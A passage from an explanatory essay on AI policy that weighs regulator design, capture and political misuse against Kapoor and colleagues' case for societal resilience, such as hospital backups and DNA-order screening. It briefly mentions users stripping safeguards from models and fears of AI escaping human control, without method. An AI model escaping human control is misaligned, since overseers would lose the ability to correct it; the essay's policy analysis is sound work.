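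Rules can also protect large companies from competition. A test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a leading developer but could ruin a start-up. Dennis Yap, who runs a small AI company in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the heaviest duties should fall on the largest developers, just as a toy plane does not have to meet the rules for an Airbus A380. Lawmakers could do this by setting a threshold based on a company's revenue or its models' abilities, which is roughly how the state laws in New York and California already work.

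Politicians can misuse a regulator too. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, warns that officials with the power to approve models would probably use it to punish companies they dislike. This is a real danger with a product that produces speech. But politics also influenced decisions without a law, when the White House restricted models in the summer of 2026. Another Cato Institute article points out that under an approval process set up by Congress, officials would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals, which the White House did not do.

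These criticisms support designing a regulator carefully more than they support having none. The Atomic Energy Commission and Boeing's self-certification both show how badly oversight can work when the overseer has a stake in the product. Public funding, published test methods and a ban on moving straight from the regulator to an AI developer would all reduce that risk. But they would also make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology, most of whom work for AI developers.

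### Preparing society instead of controlling the model

All four designs focus on the companies that develop AI, and Kapoor and colleagues think this focus is lopsided. They want several kinds of defence against AI's risks and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to work on resilience.

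They call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly treat the power of the models as the only thing that matters. They also criticise people who try to keep every institution and profession as it is. They would look for ways to improve drug testing, for example, if AI found promising drugs faster than anyone could test them.

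Most AI policy tries to change what models can do or who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes another approach, adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread. For example, hospitals can keep backups that an attacker cannot reach, software companies can fix flaws faster, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check who is ordering dangerous sequences.

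These measures work whichever model an attacker uses. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives two reasons this matters. First, some developers release models without safeguards, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from others. Second, many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people defending the software as well as people attacking it. Resilience therefore does not depend on the conditions that frontier AI meets least well, which are a test that proves a model safe and control over everyone who has a copy.

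Building resilience is also a better choice if the fears about AI prove exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies. Better backups and stronger public health services would still be useful in that case. Wildavsky made the same argument for building up general resources rather than relying on specific predictions.

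The case for resilience depends on society having time to adapt. Organisations do adopt AI slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous, but criminals don't face the same delays. A slow-moving society might therefore face attacks that use AI before it gets AI's benefits. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions partly because those institutions are slow, but reform takes time too. Resilience also can't help with a disaster that destroys the ability to recover, which is what people who expect AI to escape human control fear.

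Politicians may neglect resilience, as they neglect flood defences, because it seems to win them few votes. AI developers also have weak incentives to improve it, because they do not pay for the backups that their models make necessary. Resilience may therefore need its own binding rules, such as minimum security standards for hospitals and power companies.

Early rules for developers can also give everyone else time to prepare. The June 2026 order lets trusted organisations see powerful models early, but only if the developer agrees. Compulsory early access would help defenders even if tests could not show whether the model was safe. Its value would depend on how many flaws defenders could repair before release, and on whether smaller organisations, which rarely count as trusted partners, received the repairs in time.
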